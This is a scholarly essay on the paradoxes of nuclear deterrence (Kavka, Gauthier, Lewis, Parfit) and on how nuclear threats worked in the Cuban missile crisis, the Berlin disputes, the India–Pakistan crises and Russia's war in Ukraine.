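In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection from a rival superpower. The nation is confident that a sincere threat will work, but fears that the rival would learn of a bluff through leaks or spies. If the rival attacked anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. His definition also requires that the harm threatened and the harm prevented both be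 very large, and that the harm threatened be about equal to the harm prevented or smaller.

Kavka's nation has moral reasons not to retaliate, whereas a state that threatens to use nuclear weapons first has reason not to carry out the threat because it wants to survive. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out that these are, strictly speaking, two paradoxes, one about morality and one about serving one's own ends. They coincide if the ends are good and the stakes are high enough. In both, the reasons for having the intention are not reasons for acting on it.

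Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions. First, it can be right to intend an act one knows would be wrong, because the intention may influence other people and so prevent the occasion for the act. Second, a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention. Third, it may therefore be right for such an agent to try to corrupt himself.

The claim that the leader cannot intend to retaliate depends on what an intention is. He can swear to himself that he will retaliate, but Kavka regards this as only trying to intend it. Someone who rationally intends an act is disposed to do it because of the reasons he sees for doing it, and this leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. If he somehow became disposed to retaliate anyway, he would be disposed to act against his own judgment. A vengeful leader would not have this difficulty, because he wants to punish the attacker however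 much that harms anyone else.

A good leader would therefore have to become more like the vengeful one. He can't do this just by deciding to, so he would have to start some process that might change his values. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Strategists had already suggested handing the decision to a more willing person or to a machine, and Kavka adds the leader's own future self. If his values do change and deterrence then fails, that future self will deliberately do what the leader now thinks wrong.

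A vengeful leader can be rational if rationality concerns only how well people pursue their ends, since revenge can be one of those ends. Frederick Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the possibility that rationality requires more, and that a rational agent could not have senseless and destructive revenge as an end.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's later example, in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), involves no war or moral dilemma. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind.

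The money is harder to earn than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you realise this tonight, you expect not to drink it, and so you don't intend to. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink. The hitman would be a commitment device, solving the problem by giving you a reason to drink. Without such a reason, Kavka argues, you can't form the intention, because "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action" much as evidence constrains our beliefs.

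A deterrent intention may be psychologically easier to form than the intention to drink. The drinker knows he will face the vial within hours, while a leader who expects his threat to work has little reason to think about what he would do if it failed. The leader may sincerely believe he would retaliate because he has never examined the question closely, which a challenge would force him to do.

### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

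The philosopher David Gauthier agreed with Kavka that a rational agent cannot intend something it would be irrational to do. Kavka concluded that the agent cannot intend to retaliate, because retaliating would be irrational. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier concluded instead that retaliating must be rational, because intending to retaliate is beneficial.

Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's argument. An ordinary maximiser chooses the best act available at each moment, so he would not retaliate and can't credibly threaten to. Another kind of agent chooses the disposition, or standing policy, that is best to have, and then acts on it. This agent can deter attacks, so even by the maximiser's own standard it is better to become like him. Gauthier holds that an act derives its rationality from the policy behind it, as long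 as nothing has happened that the agent did not allow for when he adopted the policy.

Suppose commitment would reduce the chance of a challenge to 0.1 percent in the example above. The state's expected loss falls from 5 to 1, and that 1 already includes the small chance of losing 1,000. On Gauthier's view, a state that is then challenged has made a good bet and been unlucky. It took this possibility into account when it committed, he argues, so reconsidering now would count the same loss twice.

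In the reply that MacIntosh sets out, Mark Vorobej accepts for the sake of argument that agents should act on the best disposition, but argues that the best disposition changes. Before the attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate. Afterwards, the intention can no longer deter the attack, so it is best to be disposed not to retaliate. An agent who follows Gauthier's rule would therefore drop the policy, and because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely adopt it. MacIntosh adds that the later calculation does not count anything twice. The earlier calculation weighed a chance of successful deterrence against a chance of pointless destruction, and after the attack only the destruction is left to consider.

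MacIntosh nevertheless thinks that retaliation can be rational. He argues that it is rational for a leader to change his preferences if having different ones would better serve those he has now, and that a leader who came to prefer retaliation would then be rational to retaliate. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh regards the new preference as rational. Lewis considers a similar move and thinks it makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because retaliating would satisfy the implanted desire without serving the leader's desires as a whole.

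In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) tests Gauthier's view on two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the one with the bomb threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at one time accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach and that ignoring threats had earlier saved the man's life, so his disposition passes the new test. The revised view still implies that he should keep the coconut and be blown up, which is very hard to accept.

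Gauthier also proposed a criterion for choosing between theories of rationality. As MacIntosh describes it in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, we should choose the theory that would best advance the aim of rationality if people obeyed it. Parfit objects that a belief can be useful without being true. A leader might protect his country by taking a drug that convinced him suicidal retaliation was sensible, but the drug would not make retaliation sensible.

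### Lewis's reply and Gauthier's retreat

Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. Gauthier thought this inconsistent, because someone who accepts a policy must accept the actions it requires. Lewis answers that forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so he can approve of the first and condemn the second. He admits that the right act might cause the wrong one if deterrence failed.

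Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his earlier defence and distinguished threats from assurances. For example, two farmers both do better if they help each other harvest. The one whose crops ripen first will get help only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will return it. Returning it takes effort, but he still ends up better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. A threatener whose threat has failed, by contrast, is worse off carrying it out than if he had never made it.

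Gauthier concludes that it is rational to honour an earlier commitment only if doing so leaves one at least as well off as making no commitment would have. By this test he still thinks it rational to drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. A suicidal nuclear threat fails the test, because the state in the example would lose 1,000 by carrying out the threat and would have lost only 10 if it had made none.

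A policy of making many threats can sometimes be rational when a single threat would not be. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion but gain overall. In the nuclear example, the policy would have to prevent about a hundred losses of 10 to make up for one war. Gauthier writes that "a rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat," meaning one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener. He reasons that carrying out such a threat would lose more than the policy had gained.

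Kavka, Lewis and Gauthier in his later work all deny that it would be rational to carry out a threat that could bring only ruin. But an opponent cares about whether the retaliation would happen, not whether it would be rational. A leader who managed to form the intention to retaliate might still hold it when challenged, and launch. He would abandon it if he stopped to think, for the reasons Vorobej gives. A leader with ten minutes to decide may therefore be more likely to carry out his intention than one with ten days.

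### Deterring without the intention

A government can avoid the problem if it can deter without intending to do anything irrational. Kavka thinks bluffing will usually be promising, so there will be few real Special Deterrent Situations. Lewis mentions several other ways to deter without really intending to retaliate, including automatic retaliation, fear of uncontrolled rage, and leaving the other side unsure of what might happen.

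| Way out | Intention the threatener needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | None to carry out the threat | The opponent finds out |
| Leaving the response uncertain | None to use the weapons | The opponent concludes that a sane government would yield |
| Threatening only a risk | To take the risky step, but not to start a war | The opponent sees no danger, or war breaks out |
| Retaliating only if it would do some good | A real one, but to do something rational | The opponent expects that it never would do any good |

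In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Anthony Kenny distinguishes two groups among people who reject full-scale nuclear war but defend nuclear deterrence. Some think limited uses of the weapons could be legitimate. Others defend possessing the weapons but think every use would be wrong, so in their view any explicit threat would have to be a bluff. Gerald Dworkin notes in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that Kenny himself argues that deterrence is wrong because using the weapons is wrong.

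Some evidence suggests that a government can keep a nuclear bluff secret. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had agreed. At the time, NATO was publicly threatening to use them first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion by other means. If McNamara was right about the presidents, the threat was a bluff known to only a few people. This does not show that the bluff worked, since the Soviet Union may never have meant to invade.

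The advantage of a real intention over a bluff depends on how well the opponent can tell them apart. Leonard Wapner's *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (2024) replaces Kavka's infallible scanner with a fallible lie detector and cites estimates that current methods are right about 70 to 80 percent of the time. At 75 percent, someone who really intends to drink the toxin has a 75 percent chance of receiving the million dollars, while someone who only claims to has a 25 percent chance. The sincere intention therefore brings in an extra $500,000 on average, but drinking the toxin causes a day of illness.

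A similar calculation for a nuclear threat favours bluffing. Suppose war is a loss of 1,000 and yielding a loss of 10, and the chance of a challenge is 0.1 percent if the opponent thinks the threat is sincere and 50 percent if it thinks the threat is a bluff. If the opponent judges correctly three times in four, a sincere state faces a challenge about 12.6 percent of the time, and its expected loss from war is about 126. A bluffing state faces a challenge about 38 percent of the time, but it then yields, so its expected loss is only about 3.8. Sincerity does better than bluffing only if the opponent judges correctly more than 99.2 percent of the time. The calculation leaves out the damage to a bluffer's reputation, but that damage would have to be enormous to change the result.

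Kavka points out that a government can try to form the intention and bluff if that fails, so it need not choose between the two. This makes sense in his example, where a bluff alone would probably not work. With the figures just given, however, the government should hope that its attempt to form the intention fails.

A government that leaves its response uncertain does not have to lie. It can keep the weapons and say little, and it may not know itself what it would do. Lewis thinks this is easy for a country with a large arsenal, because an enemy can never rule out that the country would do worse in anger than it had planned. Plans for massive attacks already existed in the 1980s, and they frightened people whether or not anyone meant to follow them. But uncertainty helps only if the opponent cannot rule out that the government cares more than it seems to, or might act against its own interests.

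### Retaliation that might do some good

Lewis goes further and calls the paradox "good fun for philosophers" with no bearing on American deterrence. The paradox arises only if a leader knows that retaliation would be useless. After a large nuclear attack, a president would know roughly where some of the weapons had exploded, but not how much of the country would survive or whether the enemy had finished. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or persuade the enemy to stop. It might also provoke a further attack. The president could therefore sincerely intend to retaliate if, and only as far as, it seemed right at the time. Lewis thinks this intention is frightening enough to deter anyone, and that leaders who intended useless vengeance would create needless danger.

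Lewis's argument works best for retaliation after a massive attack on one's own country. It is much weaker for a threat to use nuclear weapons first. A president deciding whether to use them first over West Berlin would still have a country to protect, and the unpredictability of nuclear war would be a reason not to fire. Lewis thinks the threat would probably be credible even beyond the limits he considers prudent. He says a much smaller American arsenal once deterred Stalin, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked without it.

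A threat of shared risk fits the coercive case better. A state can sincerely intend to run a small risk of war, because doing so can still be rational after the challenge has come, but only while the opponent can still back down. If the opponent has already taken the prize and cannot return it, a 1 percent risk of war would only add an expected loss of 10 to the state's existing loss. A rational leader could not intend to run that risk, just as he could not intend a full-scale attack, although the expected loss would be smaller.

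### Is deterrence theory inconsistent?

The political scientist Frank Zagare accused strategists of overlooking this problem. In *Rationality and Deterrence* (1990), and later with Marc Kilgour in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), he argued that classical deterrence theory contradicts itself. It assumes that leaders are rational and that nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides, but it explains peace by each side's threat to fight that war if challenged. Leaders would have to be rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. In Zagare and Kilgour's alternative, a threat is credible only if the threatener would rather carry it out than back down.

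The charge is fair against massive retaliation once the Soviet Union could strike back, and against any theory that assumes a rational government would answer a limited attack with a suicidal one. It is less fair to Schelling, who starts by accepting that such an answer would be irrational. A driver who has thrown away the steering wheel does not choose to crash, because he can no longer swerve. A government that starts a risky military operation need not intend to launch a nuclear war either. The driver, the government and the opponent who gives way can all act rationally throughout.

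But, given Powell's objection, Schelling's theory is coherent for states with secure forces only if leaders who are usually rational occasionally panic, or if some accidents lead to war without a decision. Leaders on either side could then be the ones who panic. Zagare and Kilgour's approach also needs something besides rationality when a state would rather yield than fight. Such a state can deter a challenge only if its opponent mistakenly thinks the state might prefer to fight, and whether real opponents make that mistake depends on the particular governments and crises.

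## What the records of past nuclear crises show

Historians can use tapes, minutes and letters to learn what leaders feared during crises, which options they rejected and what they told their advisers. The best documented case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how the evidence grew to include transcripts of the meetings of Kennedy's secret advisory group, papers from Soviet archives and, from the late 1980s, conferences of former participants. At these conferences, participants disclosed that the Soviet Union had had tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, on the island. Years later, the National Security Archive complained that significant parts of the record were still secret.

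No archive can show how the same dispute would have ended without nuclear weapons. A leader who backed down may have feared nuclear war, an ordinary defeat or both, and he may have told his colleagues only what he wanted them to believe. Historians also mostly study disputes that became crises. In Powell's auction model, if everyone knows which side is less resolute, that side gives way at the start, so the most successful nuclear threats might leave almost no record.

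### Cuba, October 1962

Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. Kennedy had said publicly in September that the United States would not accept them there, and on October 16, after the missiles were discovered, he regretted saying so. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told his advisers (quoted in Bernstein 2012, *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*). But having made the commitment, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

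Kennedy was first inclined to bomb the missile sites in Cuba. Within a week he had chosen a naval blockade instead, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. The armed forces prepared for an air strike and an invasion in case it failed. He announced the quarantine on October 22, 1962. Two days later Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of war.

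On October 26 Khrushchev offered in a private letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he demanded in a public letter that the Americans also remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. That same day an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. The fighters that took off from Alaska to defend it carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, according to Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow.

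The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, then met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered a public promise not to invade and a private assurance that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months. Kennedy also warned that preparations for an attack were moving fast. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw his missiles.

### Did anyone raise the risk on purpose?

Marc Trachtenberg, who saw little loss of control in July 1914, saw deliberate risk-taking in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His 1985 article, which Powell quotes, found that leading American officials believed nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start one. It also found that they were willing to accept a certain risk of war and consciously manipulated that risk to affect what the Soviets could do. On the evening of October 27, for example, McNamara wanted the invasion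 preparations to continue to "keep some kind of pressure on", and Kennedy agreed. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that American generals were "itching for a fight", which suggested that the president might not be able to hold them back.

Both leaders also did much to reduce the danger. Kennedy resisted General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, who wanted more aggressive action than a blockade. Khrushchev had authorised his commanders in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons, but during the crisis he cabled them not to. When a Soviet official suggested answering an attack on Cuba with a move against Berlin, Khrushchev told him to keep that kind of advice to himself.

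These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The quarantine was more dangerous than doing nothing and less dangerous than an air strike, so Kennedy was both being cautious and manipulating risk when he chose it.

In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1987) examined the vague nuclear threats that American presidents made over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Straits and the Middle East. He concluded that the presidents were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared to face the consequences if their threats failed. If Betts is right, the presidents had usually not decided whether to carry out their threats, whereas philosophers have mostly asked whether a leader can sincerely intend to retaliate or must bluff.

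Powell's model assumes that leaders raise the risk only reluctantly, and he found Betts's evidence generally consistent with it. Kennedy's speech of October 22 also fits. He promised not to risk nuclear war "prematurely or unnecessarily" (quoted in Prologue Magazine), but he also announced the quarantine and threatened full retaliation for any missile fired from Cuba. To support the theory, though, a historian also needs signs that leaders expected the danger to influence the other side, as Trachtenberg's third finding suggests they did.

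The accidents of October 27 are harder to fit into this account, because a danger can put pressure on a government only if the government knows about it. American ships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine, and its captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered his officers to ready a nuclear torpedo. This was perhaps the nearest anyone came to a nuclear war that neither leader had decided on, but the Americans did not know the submarine had a nuclear torpedo, so the danger cannot have influenced Washington.

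Khrushchev did know about the U-2 over Cuba, and the news alarmed him. Pauly and McDermott use the crisis to show that leaders who lose control of an incident can still choose what to do next. Blanton thinks that Kennedy and Khrushchev stepped back because they both felt events were spinning out of control. Glaeser (2025) differs slightly, arguing that moving military units from peacetime routines into the field quickly caused serious command problems on both sides, but that each leader believed the other was still in control. In that case, each would have worried mainly about his own forces, which gives both leaders a reason to settle but doesn't explain why one would concede more than the other.

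Writers still disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war during the missile crisis. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*, by a reporter who covered the crisis for the *New York Times*, says the superpowers were never as close to war as people claimed. Blanton thinks the crisis was even more dangerous than policymakers realised. They may be describing different dangers, since the leaders could have been far from choosing war while some of their officers were close to starting one.

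### What the missile trade explains

Khrushchev's demands changed with the apparent danger of an American attack, which is evidence that American concessions alone do not explain why he withdrew his missiles. On October 26, when Soviet intelligence indicated that an invasion was imminent, he asked only for a promise not to invade. After a day passed without an attack, he told his colleagues he thought the Americans would not venture one, and he added the removal of the Jupiter missiles to his demands. When Dobrynin reported Robert Kennedy's warning, Khrushchev hurried to accept and gave up his demand for a public trade.

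This is good evidence that fear moved him. But Robert Kennedy had delivered the warning and the private assurance at the same meeting, so nobody can say how much each contributed at the end.

Kennedy was also willing to concede more than he did. He expected the Soviets to answer an attack on Cuba by seizing Berlin or striking Turkey, and by October 27 he was ready to accept the public trade if the only alternative was an attack. Many of his advisers thought a public trade was unacceptable because of its effect on the NATO allies. He gave up little by removing the Jupiters quietly, since he wanted them gone anyway. Each leader would therefore have settled for less than he got. Khrushchev would have had no reason to remove the missiles he had just installed without American pressure, but he still got something in return.

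The pressure also lasted longer than the familiar thirteen days. Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, records that Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until November 21, the day after Kennedy lifted the quarantine. A state making a compellent threat has to decide whether to relax when the target promises to comply or only when it has complied. The Americans waited for compliance, so both sides kept running some risk for more than three weeks after Khrushchev agreed.

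American nuclear superiority is another possible explanation. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. Trachtenberg concluded in *Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the strategic balance mattered, though he thought this revealed little about basic issues of policy. Kennedy took little comfort from it. When LeMay cited American superiority as a reason to be bolder, Kennedy answered that he was talking about "the destruction of a country". *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traced the reasoning of key members of Kennedy's advisory group and found that the feasibility of nuclear retaliation by the other side was a crucial predictor of policy choices. If superiority gave the United States any advantage, it probably did so more by frightening Soviet leaders than by making American leaders confident.

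### Coercion by limited conventional victory

The attack Khrushchev feared in October 1962 was a conventional invasion. Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College argues in *Threading the Needle* that such threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent under two conditions. The challenger needs a conventional option that would succeed within limits on where it fights, what it attacks, how much force it uses and how long the operation takes. It also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the opponent cannot expect to rescue itself by escalating. The opponent then cannot simply stand firm and must either concede or escalate to a worse conflict.

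Bowen calls this conventional options theory. It differs from Schelling's account, in which a limited war puts pressure on the enemy because it may not stay limited. Bowen argues that the challenger succeeds by controlling the danger, keeping it low enough to carry out its threat and leaving the target to decide whether to escalate.

Bowen identified thirteen demands between nuclear powers that rested at least partly on a threat of limited conventional success. Five worked, all in cases that met both conditions. Two of the thirteen come from the war in Ukraine, which was still going on when he wrote. The match with his theory is impressive, but there are few cases, and it is easier to judge a military option "effective" when one already knows how the crisis ended.

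The two accounts can be hard to separate, as the Cuban crisis shows. Bowen admits that the American option was only "somewhat limited", because it meant attacking Soviet missile sites. The commander of the Soviet missile forces in Cuba, Nikolai Beloborodov, recalled that the Americans had a ten-to-one advantage in conventional arms, and that only tactical nuclear weapons could have repelled a massive assault. The conventional threat was therefore frightening partly because nuclear weapons were the only effective military response to it. An invasion might also have been much less limited than Washington imagined.

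### Khrushchev and Berlin

Khrushchev demanded in November 1958 and again in June 1961 that the Western powers leave their half of Berlin. Both sides knew his conventional forces could take it. According to an American planning paper from before the crisis, if determined Soviet troops blocked the way to Berlin, the United States would commit no more units and would have to resort to general war.

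Bowen attributes Khrushchev's failure to the weakness of his nuclear forces, which had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961. On this view, that weakness made American threats to escalate credible. But Khrushchev did not believe them at first. In April 1961 he told the columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war that would kill hundreds of millions over the status of a city of 2.5 million. In August, after Kennedy had renewed his commitment to Berlin in a speech, Khrushchev told Warsaw Pact leaders, "Anything is possible in the United States." He dropped the ultimatum and settled for building the Berlin Wall.

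The nuclear balance can hardly have changed much between April and August, but Khrushchev's opinion of Kennedy's resolve had, which fits Powell's theory better than Bowen's. This change of opinion also counts against explaining the outcome by American superiority alone. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy in 1961 that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably reach the United States even if the Americans struck first, so the president could not treat a nuclear war as safe. Khrushchev may have stressed the danger when speaking to his allies partly because he had to explain why he was not carrying out his threat.

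Berlin is probably the best historical example of a nuclear threat protecting something that conventional forces could not, and it may also be an example of what Betts described. Kennedy wrote to General Lucius Clay, his representative in the city, that the United States would have to use nuclear weapons to save Berlin "if all else fails". Yet McNamara believed that Kennedy had accepted his private advice never to use them first. Either Kennedy changed his mind or he had never fully decided.

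### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed territory of Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil. The posts overlooked a road that supplied Indian forces. Pakistan seems to have expected India to fail to retake the heights, hesitate to widen the war, and have to accept an outside settlement.

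India retook the heights one by one without crossing the Line of Control. Its first assault on Tololing Ridge failed in May, but it captured the ridge in June and Tiger Hill, an important peak, on July 4. That day Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw his remaining troops. Analysts estimate that each country then had about eight nuclear warheads. Bowen counts Kargil as a success for conventional coercion, because Pakistan could not reverse its losses without a wider war and India could retaliate if that war became nuclear.

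Kargil is an awkward example of coercion, though, because India was taking most of the ground by what Schelling calls brute force, and Pakistan conceded only what it still held at the end. Clinton's pressure may also have contributed to the withdrawal, since Sharif could expect no American sympathy if his forces stayed. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not help it keep the territory it had seized, but they helped protect its own territory, and the nuclear danger seems to have influenced how India fought more than who won. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said that crossing the Line of Control would have risked the use of nuclear weapons, and Indian leaders accepted heavier casualties to avoid crossing it.

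In December 2001, gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, mobilised more than 500,000 troops and demanded, among other things, that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects. Pakistan banned two militant groups and promised to stop infiltration into Kashmir. It did not hand over the suspects and complied inconsistently with the rest, but India never attacked.

Bowen attributes the failure to the lack of a limited option that would work. A retired Indian admiral complained that the three services together could not find one helicopter able to fly low over rough terrain on a dark night. India's main strike forces took so long to mobilise that Pakistan had prepared its defences, and capturing even small areas would have taken at least four to six weeks. The nuclear balance was about the same as in 1999, so it cannot easily explain why the two crises ended differently.

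Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, give more weight to the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. They argue that Pakistan hinted at nuclear danger mainly to keep Washington anxious enough to restrain India. When war seemed close again in May 2002, Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days. But Yusuf and Zeb call most of Pakistan's signals "noise" and find no public evidence that it began the preparations needed to use a nuclear weapon in any of the five crises they study from 2001 to 2025.

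Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he has an interest in presenting its conduct as responsible. However, in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood, a former Indian diplomat, also thinks that India and Pakistan rely on rhetoric, rather than higher alert levels, to make the risk seem greater. In Schelling's analogy, one climber frightens the other by moving towards the edge. In these crises, a country tries to frighten a third party into restraining its rival, and the tactic fails if the third party does not intervene.

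Indian and Pakistani officials disagree about why Pakistan released an Indian pilot it captured during the crisis of February 2019. After a suicide bombing in Kashmir, India carried out an air strike inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded with strikes deliberately aimed to miss Indian military targets, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Islamabad, says that India threatened to escalate unless Pakistan returned the pilot, and that Pakistan had credible information about nine missiles ready for launch. He credits the threat for the release, while Pakistani officials describe the release as a voluntary gesture that gave India a way out.

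### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) reports that India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. On May 7 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Four days of air, drone and missile attacks followed, along with heavy firing across the Line of Control. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

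India now had much of what it had lacked in 2002. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), it could strike precisely across large parts of Pakistan without its aircraft crossing the border. On the first night it spared Pakistani military targets to show restraint. It probably lost several aircraft that night, and leaving Pakistan's air defences alone may have contributed. Bowen stresses that limits like these, which make an operation safer, can also make it less effective.

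It is hard to say whether India coerced Pakistan. Its first strikes were more a punishment and a warning about future attacks than a demand that Pakistan could meet at once. The Cipher Brief's *Here's Why the Next Clash Between India and Pakistan Could Be Even More Dangerous* argues that India's final strikes left Pakistan no choice but to agree to the ceasefire Washington had suggested. A writer for South Asian Voices thinks Pakistan performed well, and that the crisis exposed overconfidence in limited war between nuclear powers. Both governments declared victory. India most wanted Pakistan to act differently towards militant groups, and the May 10 ceasefire does little to show whether it will.

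Open nuclear threats were less prominent in the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan than in many earlier crises. On May 8 Vice President J.D. Vance said the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after alarming intelligence, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. The Stimson Center raises the possibility that American intelligence had detected a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, but nobody has confirmed it. The intelligence may instead have shown preparations to fire conventional missiles. Washington was already alarmed when Pakistan announced, on May 10, a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) calls this announcement a calculated reminder of what Pakistan could do.

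### Why crises differ

Resolve and the fear of losing control explain much of the Cuban missile crisis, while conventional forces explain more of the Kargil war. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued in 2019 that neither explanation fits every nuclear crisis. They sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation.

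A state may have an incentive to use nuclear weapons first if it fears losing a vulnerable nuclear force, if it could destroy most of the enemy's, or if it relies on nuclear threats to make up for a weak army. A crisis is easier to control when leaders have a firm hold on their weapons, know each other's red lines and can communicate, and when conventional fighting stays away from nuclear forces.

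| Type of crisis | Incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Control over escalation | What mostly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces as nuclear use gets closer | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
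| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Nuclear forces | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

At Doklam, where their borders meet Bhutan's, India and China had both promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and neither kept any near the dispute. They sent hundreds of troops without much fear of a nuclear war. At Kargil, Pakistan's policy of threatening first use gave India a reason to be careful, but the Line of Control was a clear limit, and the two governments had several ways to talk. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow took about six hours to arrive, and neither government was sure what the other would fight over.

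If this is right, Bowen's kind of coercion should work best when leaders have good control of a crisis, and Schelling's when they do not. Bowen accepts that the conventional balance matters more in controllable crises, but adds that superior forces help only if they can win within the limits.

Sorting crises into types depends on judgments that others could dispute. Bell and Macdonald see only a weak incentive for nuclear first use in the 1962 Cuban crisis, partly because Kennedy doubted that American superiority would protect his country. The crisis would have been closer to their most dangerous type if the president had thought as LeMay did, even with the same weapons. Leaders can also mistake the kind of crisis they are in. Bell and Macdonald suggest that Pakistan might have been less willing to start the Kargil war had it known that conventional forces would largely decide it.

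Control can also weaken during a crisis. In May 2025 Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attacks on India, so when India retaliated against Pakistani air defences, many Pakistanis saw the strikes as new aggression. India said its response matched Pakistan's attacks in kind and intensity, but even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have thought that strikes on Karachi and Lahore, their country's largest cities, were out of proportion to attacks on smaller Indian cities.

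## Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine

Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022, and it was still making them in late November 2026. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no treaty ally, but the United States, Britain and France, all nuclear powers, have armed it. According to CNA's *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024), Russian leaders wanted to deter the United States and NATO from joining the war and to compel them to stop military aid. They may also have hoped to frighten Ukraine into giving up territory.

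Historians do not yet have records of wartime decisions comparable to the tapes and minutes of Kennedy's meetings. Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, studied three years of public statements by Russian, Ukrainian and Western leaders, and accepts that without such records he cannot show that a threat caused a decision. Most inside accounts come from American officials, who have their own conduct to defend, and outsiders know almost nothing about what Putin told his advisers. Researchers can compare the dates of threats and decisions, but this can rule out a cause more easily than establish one.

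### Words and steps

As the invasion began on February 24, 2022, Putin warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Shortly afterwards he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat duty". *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein, 2023) found that this meant only extra staff in strategic command centres. That April the CIA's director, William Burns, said the United States had not seen "a lot of practical evidence" behind the alert (AFP, *CIA Warns Desperate Putin Poses Nuclear Threat*, 2022). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service later concluded that Russian nuclear units had carried on with their usual tasks.

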